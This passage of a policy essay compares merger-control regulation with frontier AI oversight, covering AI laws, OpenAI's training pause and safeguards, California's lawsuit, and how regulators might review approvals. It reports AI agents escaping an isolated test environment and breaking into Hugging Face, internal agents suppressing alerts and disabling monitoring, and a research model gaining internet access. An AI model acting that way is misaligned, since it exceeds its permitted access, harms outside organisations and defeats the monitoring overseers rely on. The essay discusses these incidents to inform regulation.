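| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; up to $1 million per violation |
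| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| General consumer and nuisance law | No specific duty | Lawsuits |

Unlike American merger law, which makes companies wait before closing a deal, none of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. The duties apply before harm occurs, but regulators mostly act afterward. Only the EU law explicitly lets officials take a model off the market.

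One company can be subject to several of these laws at once. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the Californian and the EU rules, and the framework covers some risks from models that the company uses only internally.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has since opposed each federal attempt to limit them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could override the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have frozen state laws on AI development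 and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard, although the patchwork of state laws will continue for now. The executive branch can act without such a law, as it did in June when it made Anthropic disable two models. But developers cannot plan for such interventions if officials do not publish the thresholds for them.

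### OpenAI's eleven-day halt

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Models must also pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.

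Three days before work resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models are harder to reason about that rigorously.

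The eleven-day halt was a small burden, even if it was longer than necessary. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 7% in that time. By comparison, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20% during development. The permanent monitoring may therefore be a much larger burden than the halt was.

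OpenAI had already made pausing the default when its staff are unsure. Under procedures it announced in August, after an earlier two-week pause, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). This works like a structural presumption. Such a strict rule makes sense when a mistaken stop wastes a few hours of computing, but it would be much harder to defend if each false alarm took a product away from millions of people.

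The system depends on the alarm going off, because being able to stop a model in 35 seconds is little help if nobody knows it needs stopping. In early October OpenAI reported that AI agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and stopping alone put it at a competitive disadvantage. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The company suggested first checking whether people can monitor the model, but it didn't say where the first limit should be or what would count as passing (*OpenAI proposes shared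 safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). Until developers settle those two points and agree who can order a stop, each company will remain in the position OpenAI was in during September.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days and that the company had ignored warnings and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

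Bonta is using general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. The size of the fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring the total to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled customers would bring it to $5 billion.

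The investigation may already have done more than a fine would. Bonta says OpenAI told his office about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has tested this claim, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. If the figures are right, a regulator who relied on public disclosures would have known of only about a third of the incidents.

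OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models reached real organizations during tests. OpenAI's argument doesn't excuse a failure to take precautions, but if the company that discloses the most gets sued, its competitors will disclose less. Regulators could reduce this risk by punishing concealed incidents much more heavily than promptly reported ones.

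California acted within four months of the attack, whereas the Justice Department took fourteen years to seek the break-up of Live Nation and Ticketmaster. The harm was also limited, as the agents got into five customer datasets and Hugging Face found no other customer-facing models or data affected. A lawsuit after a small failure can prevent a larger one, but it would be a poor response to an attack that had disabled a hospital network, because no penalty would undo the damage. The remedies Bonta wants are mostly rules of conduct, which have a weak record in merger cases.

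### Approvals that can be reopened

A regulator who approves a model after an uncertain test can plan in advance how to revisit the decision. Salop's proposal for mergers shows one way to do this. American courts often treat a merger settlement as a contract, so they may refuse to change terms that the company has complied with, even if the terms have failed. Salop would have the settlement state that its purpose is to preserve the competition that would have existed without the merger. If competition then suffered, the agency could ask the court for further remedies.

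The company would send the agency a few figures each year, such as prices, profit margins and market shares. The agency would normally review the settlement once, after three or four years, and would have to prove that the settlement had failed. If selling assets no longer made sense, for instance because the company had replaced two factories with one, the court could make the company pay back its excess profits.

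Bougette, Budzinski and Marty (2023), in *In The Light Of Dynamic Competition*, propose a similar second review for Europe. The European Commission can already change merger conditions, but it almost always does so in the company's favor. It released the drug company Takeda from a promise to sell a medicine in development, for example, after animal tests went badly and the sale ran into trouble. Bougette and colleagues knew of only one decision, on a Danish energy merger in 2006, that expressly allowed the conditions to be adjusted if they proved ineffective.

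A company that expects its conditions to be loosened and never tightened has reason to offer ones that look effective today but will soon be out of date. An AI developer, for example, could offer a filter that blocks every known jailbreak, even though users are likely to find new ones within weeks.

Under the European proposal, the second review would happen three to seven years after approval and last up to four months. The authority could loosen, tighten or replace the conditions, and possibly break up the company. Bougette and colleagues warn that it would take significant resources to review every merger the Commission had approved with conditions after an in-depth investigation. But there were only 146 such mergers between September 1990 and May 2023, or fewer than five a year. There are also few enough frontier models to make a second review automatic for each one.

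The merger timetable is far too slow for frontier models. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in three years, and the approved model would be obsolete long before its review. A first review about three months after release would suit hosted models better, since a popular one produces millions of records in that time. Some events should also trigger a review, such as a serious incident, a plan to publish the weights, or a decision to connect the model to tools that let it act for longer without supervision.

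Second reviews can also make the first decision worse. An authority that expects another chance may put off a difficult refusal, and officials find it easier to leave an existing arrangement alone than to change it. Bougette and colleagues consider letting the conditions expire automatically if nobody reviews them, but note that companies would then lobby to avoid a review. AI regulators could instead let the permission expire, so that the developer would want a review. Salop warns against routinely approving mergers on probation, partly because it is hard to compensate customers for harm in the meantime. The warning applies most strongly to published weights, because a later review can do almost nothing about them.

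### Whether later review deters investment

Developers and their customers can object that they won't invest in a model if the regulator may withdraw its approval at any time. That risk is real, but its size depends on how often the regulator can review its decision.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and should earn $1.5 billion, a profit of $500 million, and a withdrawal order would cost the developer $700 million. A single review with a 5% chance of withdrawal has an expected cost of $35 million, or 7% of the profit. If the regulator could hold such a review every quarter for three years, the chance of withdrawal at some point would be 46%, and the expected cost could reach $320 million, almost two-thirds of the profit, which most investors would take into account.

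The objection is therefore strong against unlimited review but weak against one review on a known date, with named triggers for any others. The regulator should also have to prove its case and state in the approval what evidence would change its decision. However, a developer that knows the date can behave well until it has passed. Salop would allow another review if a company raised prices afterward or had seriously misled the agency, and the same exceptions would suit AI.

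Customers who build on a model may deserve more protection than its developer. A hospital that has rebuilt its record system around a model, for example, did not create the risk but would suffer much of the harm from a sudden withdrawal. The regulator could require the developer to keep an older, safer model available, and could give customers time to switch unless the danger is immediate.

Without the option of a later review, a cautious regulator would refuse more models at the start, which would also deter investment. Salop thinks reviews could let agencies approve a few more close cases, and companies would offer better remedies if they expected somebody to check the remedies later. Companies also have less reason to exaggerate when a reviewer will later compare their claims with what happened.

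### A program for reviewing AI decisions

Reopening an approval corrects one decision, but regulators also need to find out whether their methods work. In merger control, the FTC has the most developed program for this. Its economists keep a public list of retrospective studies that use data from before and after a merger and explicitly consider how the merger affected competition. An inclusion rule like this makes it harder to collect only the studies that support one side. The FTC also classifies each study by industry, type of merger and outcome, and asks readers to send in any it has missed.

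For a 2017 report, the FTC also reviewed 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012. Staff interviewed the merged firms, the buyers of businesses those firms had to sell, and other companies in the market. They studied sales data from almost 200 firms. According to the CNMC, they counted a remedy as successful only if it had maintained or restored competition. In another study, the FTC looked at 616 purchases that five technology companies had not needed to report. An AI regulator should likewise test a sample of models below its threshold to find dangerous ones that the threshold misses.

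An AI program should begin when the regulator makes the decision. Carlton's data sheet for merger agencies, which records their predictions, could look like this for a hypothetical model:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow hosted use by vetted customers, but not publication of the weights |
| Forecast | 5% chance that the model is above the level of concern |
| Reasons | Compute and earlier models suggested a true value of 60, give or take 10, where 70 is the level of concern; the model then scored 57 on a test with a typical error of 10 |
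| What would raise the forecast | A score above 66 on a second test with half the error, or a serious incident |
| Data the developer must collect | Blocked requests, successful jailbreaks, monthly retests |
| Review date | 90 days after release |
| Reviewer | A university team that took no part in the decision |

Specifying the data in advance matters because nobody can later collect records that the developer never kept. It also stops both sides from choosing a favorable measure after they know the result.

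Because there are so few frontier models, the regulator will learn slowly whether its forecasts are accurate. Suppose it approves 20 models and gives each a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the forecasts are sound, two will be dangerous on average, but four or more will be about 13% of the time, so four would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, and would be strong evidence that the regulator is too optimistic. Twenty decisions could take years, so each record should also include forecasts that reviewers can check within weeks, such as how many jailbreaks users will find or how the model will score with better tools.

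Outsiders should do the reviews. The FTC's staff judged their own agency's orders, while Britain's competition authority commissioned Lear and the accounting firm KPMG to examine some of its decisions. Outside review is less common than it should be even in merger control. Of the 35 authorities that answered the CNMC's survey, 17 had evaluated at least one past merger in the previous decade, either themselves or through outsiders. People reviewing decisions about AI would also need to see the company's full records, including the parts they cannot publish. They could then say whether any of their conclusions depend on secret evidence.

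The FTC's list requires data from before and after a merger, so it leaves out nearly every deal that an agency stopped. An AI program should also cover the models that the regulator held back. Merger economists almost never get a randomized comparison, but in a staged release the developer could admit qualified applicants in random order. Reviewers could then compare those who got in early with those still waiting, and estimate both the harm that the early users caused and the benefit that the others missed.

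The regulator should publish its misses together with its false alarms, meaning delays that proved unnecessary. Everyone can see a miss that causes an accident, so officials who hear only about misses will become steadily stricter. Publishing only false alarms would push them to be more lenient. Including the original forecasts also lets readers distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

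### Building capacity before making rules

All of this requires skilled staff, access to information and legal authority, which take time to build. Winter and Bullock argue for "radical optionality", in which governments build these first and hold back on restrictions until it is clearer what is needed. This approach assumes that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that it will eventually need some governance. If all these assumptions hold, a government that waits for clear evidence before hiring and training people may not have them ready in time.

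The paper recommends reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, and secure ways for allied governments to share information. It also recommends legal definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute, government teams that can test models before release, and voluntary security standards to protect model weights. Taxpayers, rather than developers, would pay most of the cost.

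Preparation seems worth the money. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and shortens the response to a dangerous model from nine months to three. If the model would do $1 billion of harm a month until the response, preparation saves $6 billion. It then pays for itself if the chance of needing it in any year is above about 1.7%. Britain's competition authority is a modest example of such preparation, with data specialists who can check a company's technical claims. The European Commission failed to do this when Facebook bought WhatsApp.

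Still, the claim that these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies seems too strong. Mandatory testing can delay a release, and an official who can quickly change a legal definition can also widen it. Governments could limit that risk by requiring officials to publish their reasons for each change and letting companies appeal.

Another objection is that capacity-building can become an excuse for never restricting anything. Winter and Bullock leave open when a government should start using its new powers, so the government needs to agree on thresholds while it is still hiring. METR's review of Anthropic showed that experts without authority achieve little when a decision has to be made.
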